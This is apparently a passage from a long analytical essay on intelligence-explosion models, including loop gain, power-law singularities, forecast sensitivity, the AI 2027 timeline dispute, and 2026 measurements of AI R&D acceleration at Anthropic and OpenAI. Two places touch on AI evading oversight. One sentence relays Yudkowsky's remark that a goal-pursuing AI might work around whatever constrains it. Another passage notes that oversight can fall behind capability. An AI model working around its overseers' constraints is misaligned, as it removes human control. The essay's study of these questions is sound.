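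Retraining slows the acceleration long before that minimum is reached. Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Tom Davidson, starts from his rough estimate that software must double five times before the pace of software research doubles. For the whole loop to go twice as fast, training must also take half as long, which a company can achieve by using one more doubling of efficiency to train an equally capable model with half the compute. The pace then doubles after six doublings of software instead of five, and Davidson concludes that acceleration takes only about 20% longer. If one doubling of software were enough to double the pace, retraining would raise the number to two, a much larger proportional increase.

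His spreadsheet model gives a longer delay. It begins on the day AI takes over the research, with software efficiency doubling about once a month. Capability becomes infinite after about 5 months without retraining, but retraining extends this to 16 months if the first training run lasted 100 days and to 10 months if it lasted 30. The delay is longer because the spreadsheet starts with fast research and long training runs, whereas the 20% estimate assumes that companies have already shortened their runs by the time research is moving this fast. Retraining therefore causes a longer delay if automation arrives suddenly.

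Capability can become infinite in the spreadsheet only because training is continuous, with no wait between generations. Separate training runs with a minimum length would keep it finite. Both calculations also assume that a company can always shorten training by dividing the work among more processors. Davidson accepts that the delay could be much longer if this isn't possible.

### From human pace to machine pace

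Ord thinks it plausible that each pass improves AI by a roughly constant factor while the generation time falls towards a minimum. An intelligence explosion would then go through four phases:

1. People do the research, and capability grows exponentially at a human pace.
2. AI takes over more of the work and the generation time falls, so the growth rate rises. This is the superexponential phase.
3. The generation time reaches its minimum, and growth is exponential again at a much faster, machine pace.
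4. Capability approaches a ceiling and levels off.

Suppose each pass through the loop triples A. The first pass takes 12 months, and each later pass takes 30% less time than the one before, down to a minimum of one month. Passes reach this minimum after the seventh, about 37 months in, when A has grown about 2,200-fold. A then triples every month, which is more than 500,000-fold a year, and about 18 months after reaching the minimum it is a trillion times its starting level. Without the minimum, A would become infinite after 40 months.

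The third phase is exponential only if the factor per pass stays constant. In the delayed equation of Li and colleagues, the factor keeps rising because a larger workforce achieves more in each pass, so growth stays superexponential even with a fixed generation time. Which version is right depends on whether millions of extra researchers can achieve proportionally more within, say, a month. Trammell's argument about the limits of parallel work suggests that at some point they can't, which favours Ord's version.

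Either version can be dangerous without a singularity. Ord points out that if AI made research ten times as fast without changing the shape of the growth curve, a decade of progress would still happen every year.

### Where growth could stop

A ceiling is a level that capability can't exceed. Ord represents it by subtracting a second term from the growth law:

dA/dt = f(A) − h(A),

where h is negligible at first and catches up with f at the ceiling.

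Ord distinguishes several possible ceilings on intelligence. Even a perfect reasoner would have to run experiments to learn about the world, and might be unable to predict chaotic systems. Below that level, energy and matter could limit intelligence, or the best possible silicon chip or neural network could fall well short of what other designs would allow. Training data may lack the information needed for certain skills. An explosion could also stall earlier because of a weakness in the AI that started it. Different intelligence explosions might therefore end at different levels, and might not come close to perfect rationality.

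Forethought estimates, with large uncertainty, that software could become about a trillion times (12 orders of magnitude) more efficient before reaching physical limits. It assumes that training the first AI to match top human experts takes 10^29 calculations, compared with about 10^24 for a human learning over a lifetime, so matching human efficiency would account for five of the 12 orders of magnitude. The other seven are a much more speculative estimate of how far software could surpass the brain. Better chips might add about six orders of magnitude, and producing more of them on Earth another five.

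At today's rate of roughly threefold a year, software would take about 25 years to improve a trillionfold, which is about 40 doublings. In an explosion, the time would depend heavily on the fastest pace the loop allows. Forethought considers one doubling a day conceivable, since companies could test some post-training improvements that quickly. With the exponents of the 17-month example, software would need about 18 doublings to reach that pace from one doubling every 4.5 months, and the remaining 22 would take about three weeks. If the fastest pace were one doubling a month, software would reach it after five or six doublings, and the remaining 34 or so would take nearly three years.

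These calculations are too optimistic because they keep r constant all the way to the ceiling. Chan and colleagues note that r must eventually fall below 1 as AI approaches physical limits. Progress would then begin to slow, possibly far below the ceiling. Forethought considers it fairly plausible that a software explosion would slow after only about three orders of magnitude. Further acceleration would then depend on better chips and new factories, which would add months or years of waiting to each round of improvement.

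## What it means for such a system to be unstable

Writers on intelligence explosions use the word "unstable" for at least three claims. One is that each improvement causes so much further improvement that the total has no limit. Another is that steady exponential growth would require an unlikely coincidence, so growth must either accelerate or fade. People also call a forecast unstable when a small error in its inputs moves the predicted date by years. These claims need separate tests, because a model can satisfy one and fail another. (A small gap between two competitors may also widen, but modelling that takes a second equation.)

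### Loop gain

Suppose one improvement to an AI system leads to k further improvements of the same size on the next pass round the feedback loop. Those lead to k² on the pass after that, then k³, and so on. The number k is the loop gain, a different quantity from the constant k in the power law. When k is below 1, the total, including the original improvement, is

1 + k + k² + k³ + … = 1/(1−k).

If each pass adds k times as much as the one before, an initial improvement of 1 unit leads to a total of 1/(1 − k) units when k is between 0 and 1. The total is 2 for k = 0.5, 10 for k = 0.9 and 100 for k = 0.99. At k = 1 every pass adds as much as the one before, and above 1 every pass adds more, so in both cases the total has no limit.

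Yudkowsky illustrates the threshold with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started at the University of Chicago on 2 December 1942. In the reactor, k was the average number of new neutrons that each neutron produced by splitting uranium atoms. The team pulled out a neutron-absorbing rod in steps. After each step but the last, the neutron level rose and then settled at a new value because k was still below 1. After the last step, k was 1.0006, and the neutron level doubled every two minutes until the team shut the reactor down 28 minutes later.

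Each doubling took as long as two minutes only because 0.6% of the neutrons came out late, from the decay of fission products. The neutrons that came out immediately gave a k of 0.9946, too low to keep the reaction going. If they alone had given a k of 1.0006, the neutron level would have doubled every tenth of a second, and that afternoon's 14 doublings would have taken 1.4 seconds. Loop gain determines whether a reaction sustains itself, and loop gain and generation time together determine how fast it grows.

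Fermi knew about the delayed neutrons beforehand. Someone who only extrapolated the instrument readings would have had no warning of how sharply the reaction could speed up. Yudkowsky argues that nobody understands the improvement of AI as well as Fermi understood uranium, so he hopes to answer only rough questions, such as whether k is above or below 1. He does not offer the reactor as evidence about AI, and he notes that an AI pursuing a goal might work around whatever stands in its way, while uranium doesn't push the control rod back out.

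A loop with a constant gain above 1 grows exponentially, potentially without limit, but its growth rate doesn't rise. In a nuclear explosion, k is around 2.3, so each generation of neutrons is about 2.3 times as large as the last, and the growth rate stays the same for as long as k does. This corresponds to p = 1 in the power law.

Yudkowsky made a stronger claim about AI in an earlier debate with the economist Robin Hanson. The 2012 essay *Why AI may not foom* quotes him as saying that a loop of this kind should either "peter out rapidly" or "go FOOM", his word for a sudden, enormous rise in ability. The essay objects that the reactor comparison doesn't show how long an AI would take to improve itself. It also argues that the loop might do neither, since an AI that ran out of quick insights could fall back on a slower, more exhaustive search.

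The essay gives the example of an AI that, after 80 years of work by the world's AI researchers, matches all of them together. If it adds one more year's worth of progress each year, its software improves by about 1.25% a year and takes some 55 years to double. This shows that a self-sustaining loop can go decades without dramatic change. The example is a poor forecast, however, because it assumes that the AI would work no faster than the people it replaced and would get no extra hardware. In Yudkowsky's own 2013 paper, the view that AI would speed up the economy gradually corresponds to a k slightly above 1.

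### Why returns below 1 do not stop growth

Loop gain and the returns to research, r, both have a critical value of 1, but falling below it has different consequences. If loop gain is constant and below 1, capability has a ceiling, as in the earlier example of machines whose gains halved each time and never totalled more than 20 points. If r is below 1 and AI does all the research, the growth rate keeps falling, but capability still rises without limit. In the earlier example with p = 0.5 and an initial growth rate of 10%, capability rises by 0.10 in the first year, 0.15 in the tenth and 0.60 in the hundredth.

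The difference arises because a neutron disappears when it splits an atom, whereas a better training method keeps speeding up research in every later year. The geometric series counts the direct effect of each improvement only once, so it gives the wrong total when knowledge accumulates.

The same series does apply to the growth rate in the economists' model. Suppose AI does all the research and the computing power that runs it grows at a steady rate n. The number of AI researchers then grows at the rate g + n, since both better software and extra computers add to it. For capability to grow steadily, g must be r times the growth of research effort:

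g = r(g + n), which gives g = rn/(1−r).

Without the feedback, research effort would grow at n and capability at rn. The feedback multiplies the long-run growth rate by 1/(1−r), which is 2 at r = 0.5 and 10 at r = 0.9. Here r is a loop gain, and no steady growth rate exists when it is 1 or above. If computing power stops growing, n is zero and the growth rate falls towards zero, though capability keeps rising.

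Even if r is below 1, say 0.9, progress could be very fast for as long as companies kept adding computers.

### The knife-edge

With a fixed stock of computers, full automation gives p = 1 + λ − β, so steady exponential growth requires λ and β to be exactly equal. Economists call such a condition a knife-edge. If λ and β differ by any amount, the growth rate eventually rises without limit or falls toward zero. Since λ measures how well researchers work in parallel and β measures how quickly good ideas run out, there is no obvious reason for them to match, and exponential growth under full automation seems unlikely.

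David Roodman's analysis for Open Philanthropy describes a similar difficulty in models of the whole economy. Robert Solow's standard model produces steady growth because he assumed that technology improves at a fixed rate, whatever happens in the economy. Roodman instead allowed some output to be invested in better technology, as it is in factories and education. The steady growth disappeared, and each input either grew to infinity in a finite time or decayed towards zero.

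One illustration starts with one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, which together produce one unit of output. Over a generation, investment adds one unit to each. Doubling the labour, capital and skills doubles output, and doubling the technology doubles it again, so output is now 4. The next generation can invest four times as much, which raises every input from 2 to 6 and output to 36. Another round would raise every input to 42 and output to 1,764, so output would have grown 4-fold, then 9-fold, then 49-fold. In Solow's model, technology follows a fixed path, so this acceleration cannot start.

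The knife-edge argument has two weaknesses. One is that a small departure from p = 1 can take a very long time to matter, as in the earlier example where p = 1.01 put the singularity 1,000 years away. Even if capability starts by doubling every 4.5 months, with p = 1.01 the growth rate rises by only about a tenth in five years, while capability grows more than 10,000-fold, so any forecast that people would act on can treat the growth as exponential.

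The argument's more serious weakness is that it assumes a power law with constant exponents. Under other laws, exponential growth does not require a coincidence. In Ord's four phases, growth becomes exponential again once the generation time reaches its minimum, whatever rate it settles at. Li and colleagues note that their model also has no singularity if the growth rate levels off, and they call the singularity a property of "the idealised power law". Growing computing power has a similar effect, since the formula rn/(1−r) gives a steady growth rate for every r between 0 and 1.

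The argument supports only a narrower claim, that exponential growth is a special case if hardware is fixed, AI does all the research and the exponents stay constant. Nobody has shown that the exponents would stay constant over the many doublings of an intelligence explosion, and r at least must eventually fall as software approaches physical limits.

The threshold also affects what a deliberate slowdown could achieve. Li and colleagues consider a company that moves some of its AI researchers from capability work to other work, such as safety. With the exponents of the 17-month example, moving half of them permanently makes the singularity take about 2.6 times as long to arrive but doesn't prevent it, because moving a constant share slows growth but doesn't change p. To bring growth down to exponential, the share moved has to rise with capability, reaching 47% when capability is ten times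 its starting level and 85% when it is a thousand times. If the share rises more slowly, there is still a singularity, and if it rises faster, growth is slower than exponential. These figures cover only capability, not whether oversight keeps up with it. In another example from Li and colleagues, growth is exponential and nearly all the researchers end up working on oversight, yet oversight still falls further and further behind.

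### How errors in p move the date

The time to a singularity in a power law is

t* = 1/((p−1)g₀).

A 10% error in the starting growth rate g₀ changes the time until that date by about 10%, whatever p is. An error in p has a much larger effect when p is near 1, because the formula depends on p only through p − 1. The table uses a starting growth rate that would double capability every 4.5 months if it stayed constant.

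| Estimated p | Time to singularity | Time if the true p is 0.05 lower |
|---|---|---|
| 1.39 | 17 months | 19 months |
| 1.20 | 32 months | 43 months |
| 1.10 | 5.4 years | 10.8 years |
| 1.05 | 10.8 years | never |

The same small error changes the result by about two months in the top row and by more than five years in the third. No available estimate of p for AI research is accurate to anywhere near 0.05.

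Li and colleagues forecast the time to a singularity by turning one of Ho and Whitfill's 90% intervals for r, 0.73 to 2.09, into a probability distribution and holding β at 1.01. They find a 74% chance that r is above 1. If it is, the median time to the singularity is 17 months, but there is a 15% chance that it takes over five years and a 7% chance that it takes over ten.

Each time the waiting period doubles, the chance that the singularity is still to come roughly halves, and this continues indefinitely. The periods from 10 to 20 years, 20 to 40 years and so on therefore each add about the same amount to the average waiting time. Because there are infinitely many of these periods, the average is infinite, even though every case it includes ends in a singularity. This happens whenever the distribution allows values of p arbitrarily close to 1. An average date reported from a simulation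 of such a model depends on arbitrary details, such as where the simulation stops counting. The median doesn't have this problem, but it doesn't show how long the delay might be.

### When ideas arrive at random

Even if p were known exactly, luck could affect the date. The power law treats progress as smooth, but real research depends on separate discoveries whose timing is unpredictable. Li and colleagues therefore build a model in which ideas arrive at random. Each idea multiplies capability by some factor above 1, and the average wait for the next idea is inversely proportional to A^(p−1).

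Adding chance to the model provably doesn't change the threshold. If r is above 1, capability reaches infinity in a finite time with certainty, and if r is 1 or below, it never does. This holds for any distribution of idea sizes, provided that the ideas are independent and always help. The proof doesn't cover the setbacks that occur in real research, such as a promising method that wastes a large training run.

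Chance spreads out the possible dates, and how much depends on how large the ideas are. The table uses the exponents from the 17-month example.

| Each idea multiplies capability by | Average time to singularity (months) | 90% range (months) | Chance within a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 16.7 | 15.5 to 17.9 | almost zero |
| 1.1 | 17.0 | 13.4 to 21.0 | 0.7% |
| 2 | 19.0 | 9.7 to 31.9 | 14% |
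| 10 | 25.2 | 6.9 to 57.0 | 20% |

If progress depends on a few large ideas, a single slow discovery near the beginning can delay everything by a year or more, whereas with many small ideas the short and long waits largely cancel out. Li and colleagues say that nothing in the data corresponds directly to idea size, so nobody knows which row is closest to AI research.

As the singularity approaches, the forecast becomes more precise in days but not as a percentage of the time left. If all ideas are the same size, each one shortens all later waits by the same factor, so the remaining process is always a faster copy of the whole. If each idea doubles capability, the standard deviation of the remaining time is always 37% of its average, which is seven months when the average is 19 months and about three weeks when it is two months. This assumes the observer already knows p. An observer still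 learning p could become more certain as evidence came in.

Suppose a government's response takes a year to complete, and it wants to be 95% sure of finishing in time. In this model, with ideas that double capability, it must begin while the expected doubling time is still at least 5.6 months. The example starts at 4.5 months, so the government could not be 95% sure even if it began on the first day.

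### Random shocks in world output

Roodman had hoped that randomness would make a singularity in economic growth possible rather than inevitable. His model lets the growth rate of world output rise as output rises, and adds random shocks that can resemble events such as plagues or bursts of invention. Calibrated to output since 10,000 BCE, it produces many alternative histories from the same starting point. In a sample of 20, output reached infinity by 3000 BCE in one history and had not done so by 5000 CE in others.

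The shocks shifted the date of the singularity by thousands of years but hardly affected whether it happened. Starting from 10,000 BCE, the chance of never reaching infinity was one in 100 million, and the median date was 1527. Starting from 2019, the chance of never reaching infinity fell to one in 10^69. These probabilities hold only if the equation is right, and it fits some of the past poorly. Actual output in 1820 was at the 95th percentile of what the equation predicted from earlier history, and output was also surprisingly high in 1870 and 1913.

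Roodman therefore interprets the predicted infinities as a sign of instability, not as a forecast of infinite output. By instability he means that the human economy tends to diverge from any steady path in the long run. Output might spike, plunge or do both in turn, as in his simulation where growth used up natural resources and output then collapsed. This claim is weaker than a forecast of explosion, and better supported. World output has tended to grow faster as it got larger, but the data contain no global collapse from which to judge the odds of a plunge. His interpretation also gives no date for a spike or a plunge.

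### The dispute over the AI 2027 curve

A forecast that relied on this kind of curve caused a public argument in 2025. In April of that year the AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters, published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI becomes superintelligent in 2027. An accompanying model estimated when a leading company would have a "superhuman coder", an AI that could do any coding task its best engineer could, only much faster and more cheaply. The simpler of the model's two methods extrapolated METR's measurements of the length of tasks that AI can complete with an 80% success rate.

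The forecasters gave 45% weight to a superexponential version of the trend. It started with tasks of 15 minutes and a first doubling that took 4.5 months, and each later doubling took 10% less time than the one before. The doubling times add up to 4.5/0.1 = 45 months, when the task length becomes infinite. This is a power law with p of about 1.15. The model also included a separate speed-up from AI helping with research, so even the version labelled "exponential" accelerated.

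The best-known criticism is *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, published in June 2025 by a computational physicist who writes under the pseudonym titotal. Titotal pointed out that the starting task length doesn't affect the date of the infinity, so an AI that could manage only a nanosecond of work would reach infinity on the same day as one that could manage 15 minutes. The date depends entirely on the first doubling time and the 10% reduction, yet the original model treated the 10% as certain, with little justification.

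titotal also fitted two curves to METR's 11 data points. Both matched the data about equally well and both were superexponential. One reached infinity by 2030, while the other, which has no singularity, reached tasks of only a few months by then. With so few measurements, the choice of curve determined the forecast.

In *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* (December 2025), the forecasters agreed that many curves fit the data and said they relied mainly on two conceptual arguments. The first is that an AI better than people at tasks of every length would have an infinite task length by definition, so the trend must eventually become vertical if such an AI is possible. The second is that long tasks draw on the same few skills, such as planning and noticing mistakes, so going from 1,000-year tasks to 2,000-year tasks should be easier than going from one-minute tasks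 to two-minute tasks.

titotal had rejected both arguments in advance, on the grounds that a person given long enough could accomplish almost anything, and that AI systems have far fewer examples of long tasks to learn from. The forecasters' first argument seems sound if an AI counts as successful whenever it can do what people can. But it shows only that the curve must become vertical at some point. It doesn't show that the acceleration has begun or that each doubling takes 10% less time. On the original curve, AI would go from tasks of 1,000 working years to tasks of 10,000 in about five weeks, and neither argument explains why progress should be that fast.

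The forecasters replied to the nanosecond objection that a lower starting point should go with a longer first doubling time, because the ease of each doubling depends on how capable AI already is. This is a fair defence. In any power law the time left depends only on p and the current growth rate, so the property that titotal found strange is not a mistake specific to this model. However, the forecast can only be as reliable as its estimates of those two numbers.

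One of the forecasters, Eli Lifland, tried to estimate how much less time each doubling of task length takes than the one before. He judged how much harder some increases in task length are than others, without looking at what reduction his answers implied. His comparison of hours with weeks implied a reduction of 7% per doubling, and his comparison of weeks with years implied 30%. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months and the reduction is constant, task length becomes infinite after 64 months at 7% and after 15 months at 30%. The group settled on a median of 8%, which gives 56 months.

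The critics titotal and Peter Johnson found errors in the model. Fixing these, along with a few smaller improvements, moved Lifland's median date for a superhuman coder from August 2027 to November 2029. The estimated chance of one by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to 30%. Fixing one programming error, which titotal found in the part of the model where AI speeds up research, accounted for nine months of the delay.

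The group then replaced the model. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding about three to five years later than the old model, with a median of 2032 for a superhuman coder. Most of the change came from lower estimates of how much AI speeds up research before it fully automates coding. The new model kept the superexponential trend but let users switch to an exponential or slower one.

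That choice still has a very large effect. Thomas Kwa, in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), reports that the parameter controlling the shape of the trend could by itself move the date of automated coding from 2028 to 2049. He considers task length too poorly defined to settle that parameter's value. His own model has eight parameters instead of 33 and leaves out both superexponential growth in task length and full automation, so it has no singularity. Its median date for automating 99% of AI research is still 2032, which shows that a model can forecast very rapid automation without the disputed curve. The two models' agreement is limited support for that date, since Kwa adapted his model from the group's and took many of his parameter values from other forecasts.

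## Whether AI progress is already speeding up

Until 2026, outsiders judged the pace of AI research mostly from the models companies released. That year Anthropic and OpenAI published measurements of their own research, and Anthropic let METR examine its internal data. The results are the most direct evidence so far of how strong the feedback loop is. However, they describe people working with AI assistance, while the conditions for an explosion concern research that AI does alone.

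### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) appeared on 5 November. METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free tokens, which it used mainly to analyse data. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a commentary by the blogger thezvi, quotes METR's list of what its staff could see, which includes benchmark scores of unreleased models, records of algorithmic efficiency, training compute, headcount, staff surveys and about 15 interviews. In a few cases, Anthropic judged the information too sensitive to share.

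METR's main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, known as AECI. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. After weighing its other evidence, METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR said it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

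Anthropic's own estimates had been lower. The document accompanying its Haiku 5.5 model reported a speed-up of 1.7. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's figure is higher because it includes newer models that Anthropic had not released. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic finished training three of them between July and October. thezvi notes that one could argue from the public models alone that scores jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise rose at the old pace. The unreleased models make that argument much harder to defend, but nobody outside can test them.

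The confidence interval covers only part of the uncertainty. Bot Mutiny reports that METR's estimate ranged from 1.1, which would mean hardly any acceleration, to 2.9 under other choices of analysis, and was 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR said the 1.4 figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models. METR also warned that the index covers tasks with easily checked answers, which could exaggerate the real improvement, and that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow.

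Anthropic had the right to redact anything non-public, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a post in which Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions. He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would help other developers go faster too. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement on the central question. METR writes that much of the missing evidence had several plausible interpretations, so it did not settle the question even for those who saw it.

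METR separately compared the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report and found that the public version understated the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

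### Activity and progress

Most of the other figures from inside the companies measure activity, such as how much staff use AI, how much code they produce and how many tasks they hand over to AI. Activity can grow a great deal while capability grows only a little faster than before.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 18 November, reports both kinds of measure. In October, each researcher's AI agents did the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour working days per calendar day, 11 times as much as in May. The median researcher used about $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, up from $1,500 in September. Between March and October, the agents' estimated success rate when working unaided rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours.

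These success rates come from tasks that researchers chose to delegate, not from a fixed test. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that changes in that choice may explain part of the rise. Researchers who learn which jobs agents do well, and delegate more of them, will see higher success rates even if the agents stay the same. The rates could also understate the agents' improvement if growing confidence led researchers to delegate harder work.

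OpenAI's measure of progress rose much less than its agents' working time, which grew 11-fold. Its internal version of the Epoch index showed frontier models gaining 16.4 points a year since August 2025, compared with Epoch AI's own estimate of 14 points a year since late 2024, according to the Russian article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). That is 17% faster, but the comparison is rough because the two indices and periods differ. The 16.4-point average also includes months before the boom in agent use, and some of the effect of October's agents will appear only in models that finish training months later.

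OpenAI also asked 101 research staff what they would give up for three months to keep their coding agents. The median answer was 40% of their team or 30% of its computing power. If 60% of a team with agents does as much as the whole team without them, the agents multiply the value of each person's work by about 1.7. People may exaggerate when answering a hypothetical question, but this figure is in the same range as METR's and far below an estimate based on agent hours alone.

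One reason for the gap may be that people still supply most of the ideas. OpenAI's researchers credited people with all the core ideas they named for GPT-6 Astra, the company's September model. For its November successor, pre-training researchers said they had developed some ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Agents were also uneven at routine work, succeeding at 79% of assignments to monitor training runs but only 25% of those to write code for running models. When a process is limited by its slowest steps, adding agents to the other steps does little to speed it up.

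Anthropic's figures show a similar gap. In the second quarter of 2026, its engineers merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. Anthropic called this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the true gain in productivity, because lines of code don't measure quality. Thomas Kwa (2026) of METR tried to convert the figure into research output. He assumed that a line of code was worth as much as before, and every standard economic model he tried then implied that coding agents alone had more than doubled a researcher's effective output. Others at METR disagree with his assumptions and conclusion. Even if he is right, doubling each researcher's output would not double the company's progress unless computing power and the other inputs grew as much.

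In September, Anthropic reported that Claude "led" more than 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February (Patel 2026, *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*). The share of work delegated to Claude doesn't translate directly into speed. If research consists of tasks in fixed proportions, and Claude does 26% of them without using any human time, people can concentrate on the other 74% and finish about 1.35 times as fast. The total speedup could be higher, since Claude also helps with the work that people lead, or lower, if people spend much of the saved time checking Claude's results.

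The trend in that share is more striking than its level. In one extrapolation that thezvi quotes, Claude leads most of Anthropic's internal research by mid-2027, and near-full automation is plausible by the end of that year. This assumes that the rest of the work is no harder to hand over than the first quarter of the work was. OpenAI's uneven success rates give some reason to doubt that assumption.

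Staff surveys produce the largest estimates. In informal Slack polls, Anthropic employees using the company's most capable internal model reported being about 12 times as productive as without AI. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence because people gave them with little thought and one person's productivity gain is not the same as the company's. If the figure were accurate, the 12-fold rise in productivity would have only doubled the pace of progress, an increase of about 21% for each doubling of effective labour. That is roughly what one would expect if compute for experiments, rather than labour, were the main constraint. Exaggerated answers would produce the same pattern, so the polls can't show whether compute was scarce or staff overestimated their gains.

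### How much of the acceleration is due to AI

Progress could have accelerated because of more computing power, more staff or an idea that people had without AI's help, and none of these would be evidence of a strong loop. METR guessed that AI caused most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%, but stressed how uncertain this was. It thought other causes had probably played a large part in late 2025. If METR's central figures are right, the pace of progress doubled, but would have risen to only about 1.2 times its former level without AI. AI therefore made progress about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise have been.

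METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speed-up. Training compute may have kept growing, but METR ruled out that its growth had accelerated. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, gave a compatible account in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), writing that algorithmic progress had dominated the growth in model capabilities in recent years. Anthropic used fewer than 10^26 operations to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier. Public estimates of their training compute had typically been too high.

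If outsiders increasingly overestimated training compute, they also underestimated how fast algorithms were improving, so historical estimates of r based on their figures would be too low. But Kaplan's account does not show that AI produced the better algorithms. He also described compute as perhaps the most important resource for AI research, which fits the view that a shortage of experiments could limit what additional researchers achieve.

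An earlier acceleration shows that a different cause can look like feedback. Epoch AI found that the best score on its own index had grown almost twice as fast since April 2024 as over the previous two years. The change roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and with greater use of reinforcement learning. Few would credit that speed-up to AI doing AI research, because AI did very little of it at the time. A new training method has therefore nearly doubled the growth rate once already, so the size of the 2026 acceleration alone does not show whether feedback or another such method caused it. METR's case depends on its interviews, its view of Anthropic's records and its exclusion of compute, and Anthropic redacted much of that.

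In September 2026, before METR's report appeared, the author and technologist Ramez Naam estimated that the loop was 5 to 10 times too weak to sustain itself. That is a gain of 0.1 to 0.2, where 1 is the threshold for self-sustaining acceleration. His estimate is far lower than the gain of about 0.6 implied by the figures of Cunningham and colleagues, in which each index point adds 9% more research effort and 15% is needed.

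Naam's estimate and METR's are closer than they seem. When outside inputs grow steadily, a loop with gain k multiplies the long-run growth rate by 1/(1−k). Naam's range for k gives a multiplier of 1.11 to 1.25. METR's central figures, with AI making progress 1.7 times as fast, imply a gain of about 0.4. At the bottom of METR's range, progress is only 1.3 times as fast as before, and AI accounts for a speed-up of about 1.2 times, which is within Naam's range.

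So progress at Anthropic could have doubled, mostly because of AI, while the loop remained at less than half the strength it needs to sustain itself. But the formula assumes that growth has settled at its new rate and that k stays fixed, and neither assumption fits a company where AI's share of the work was rising from month to month. The gain could be 0.2 one year and 0.6 the next, so an estimate made at one moment is a poor basis for confidence about 2028.

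### How the scale affects the answer

METR's "twice as fast" means twice as many index points a year. Whether that also doubles the growth rate g depends on what a point measures. Cunningham and colleagues use a conversion in which each doubling of algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points. The index is then logarithmic in efficiency, so a steady gain of 14 points a year means that efficiency grows exponentially, doubling about every four months.

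Chess ratings are logarithmic in the same way. A gain of 400 Elo points multiplies a player's odds against a given opponent by ten, so a program that gains 100 points every year raises its odds by about 78% a year. A plot of the odds gets steeper over time, but it represents the same steady progress as the ratings.

Some changes of scale alter the growth exponent p without altering the forecast. Suppose A follows the power law dA/dt = kA^p, but researchers measure B = A^q, where q is a positive number. Then B also follows a power law, with exponent

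1 + (p−1)/q.

If p is 1.5 and q is 2, the exponent for B is 1.25. But B's growth rate is twice A's, so the time to the singularity, 1/((p−1)g), is the same for both. Two studies can therefore report different values of p for the same process and both be right, though they will agree on whether p is above 1.

Other changes of scale affect even that, as with the average time between mistakes, which becomes infinite when an AI stops making them. METR's 50% time horizon has the same property. Take an AI that makes fatal mistakes at random, at an average rate of h per hour. It gets through a task of T hours without one with probability e^(−hT), so its 50% time horizon is 0.69/h. Now let h fall by the same amount every year:

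| Year | Mistakes per 100 hours | 50% time horizon (hours) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 6.9 |
| 1 | 8 | 8.7 |
| 2 | 6 | 11.6 |
| 3 | 4 | 17.3 |
| 4 | 2 | 34.7 |
| 5 | 0 | infinite |

The time horizon follows a power law with p = 2, the same law as von Foerster's population curve, and reaches its singularity in year 5. The values in the middle column change linearly. If the number of mistakes halved each year instead, the horizon would grow exponentially and never reach infinity. It would be hard to tell the two patterns apart from the first two or three years of data.

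No single index of AI capability is the correct one, so it helps to compare several. Epoch AI fitted different curves to four measures and found strong evidence of acceleration since 2023 in three of them. The best fit was a pair of straight lines, with the line for reasoning models two to three times as steep as the line for other models. Several smoothly accelerating curves also fitted individual measures well, so Epoch AI could not settle on a precise growth rate. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that capabilities relevant to AI research were improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure.

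### What a doubled growth rate implies for later years

Even a perfect measurement of the acceleration so far would not show how it will continue, because a growth rate that has risen for a few years fits both kinds of law Ord describes, those with a singularity and those without.

In METR's benchmark result, for example, the later rate of progress is 1.9 if the earlier rate is set to 1. Each rate is an average, treated here as the rate at the middle of its period. The midpoints are mid-December 2024 and the start of April 2026, about 15.5 months apart. The table shows how progress would continue from there under four assumptions: the growth rate jumped once and then stayed constant, or it keeps rising by a fixed amount, by a fixed percentage or according to a power law.

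| Start of | Single jump | Fixed amount | Fixed percentage | Power law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | 1.9 | 1.9 | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| October 2026 | 1.9 | 2.2 | 2.4 | 2.9 |
| April 2027 | 1.9 | 2.6 | 3.1 | 6.3 |
| October 2027 | 1.9 | 2.9 | 4.0 | infinite since September |

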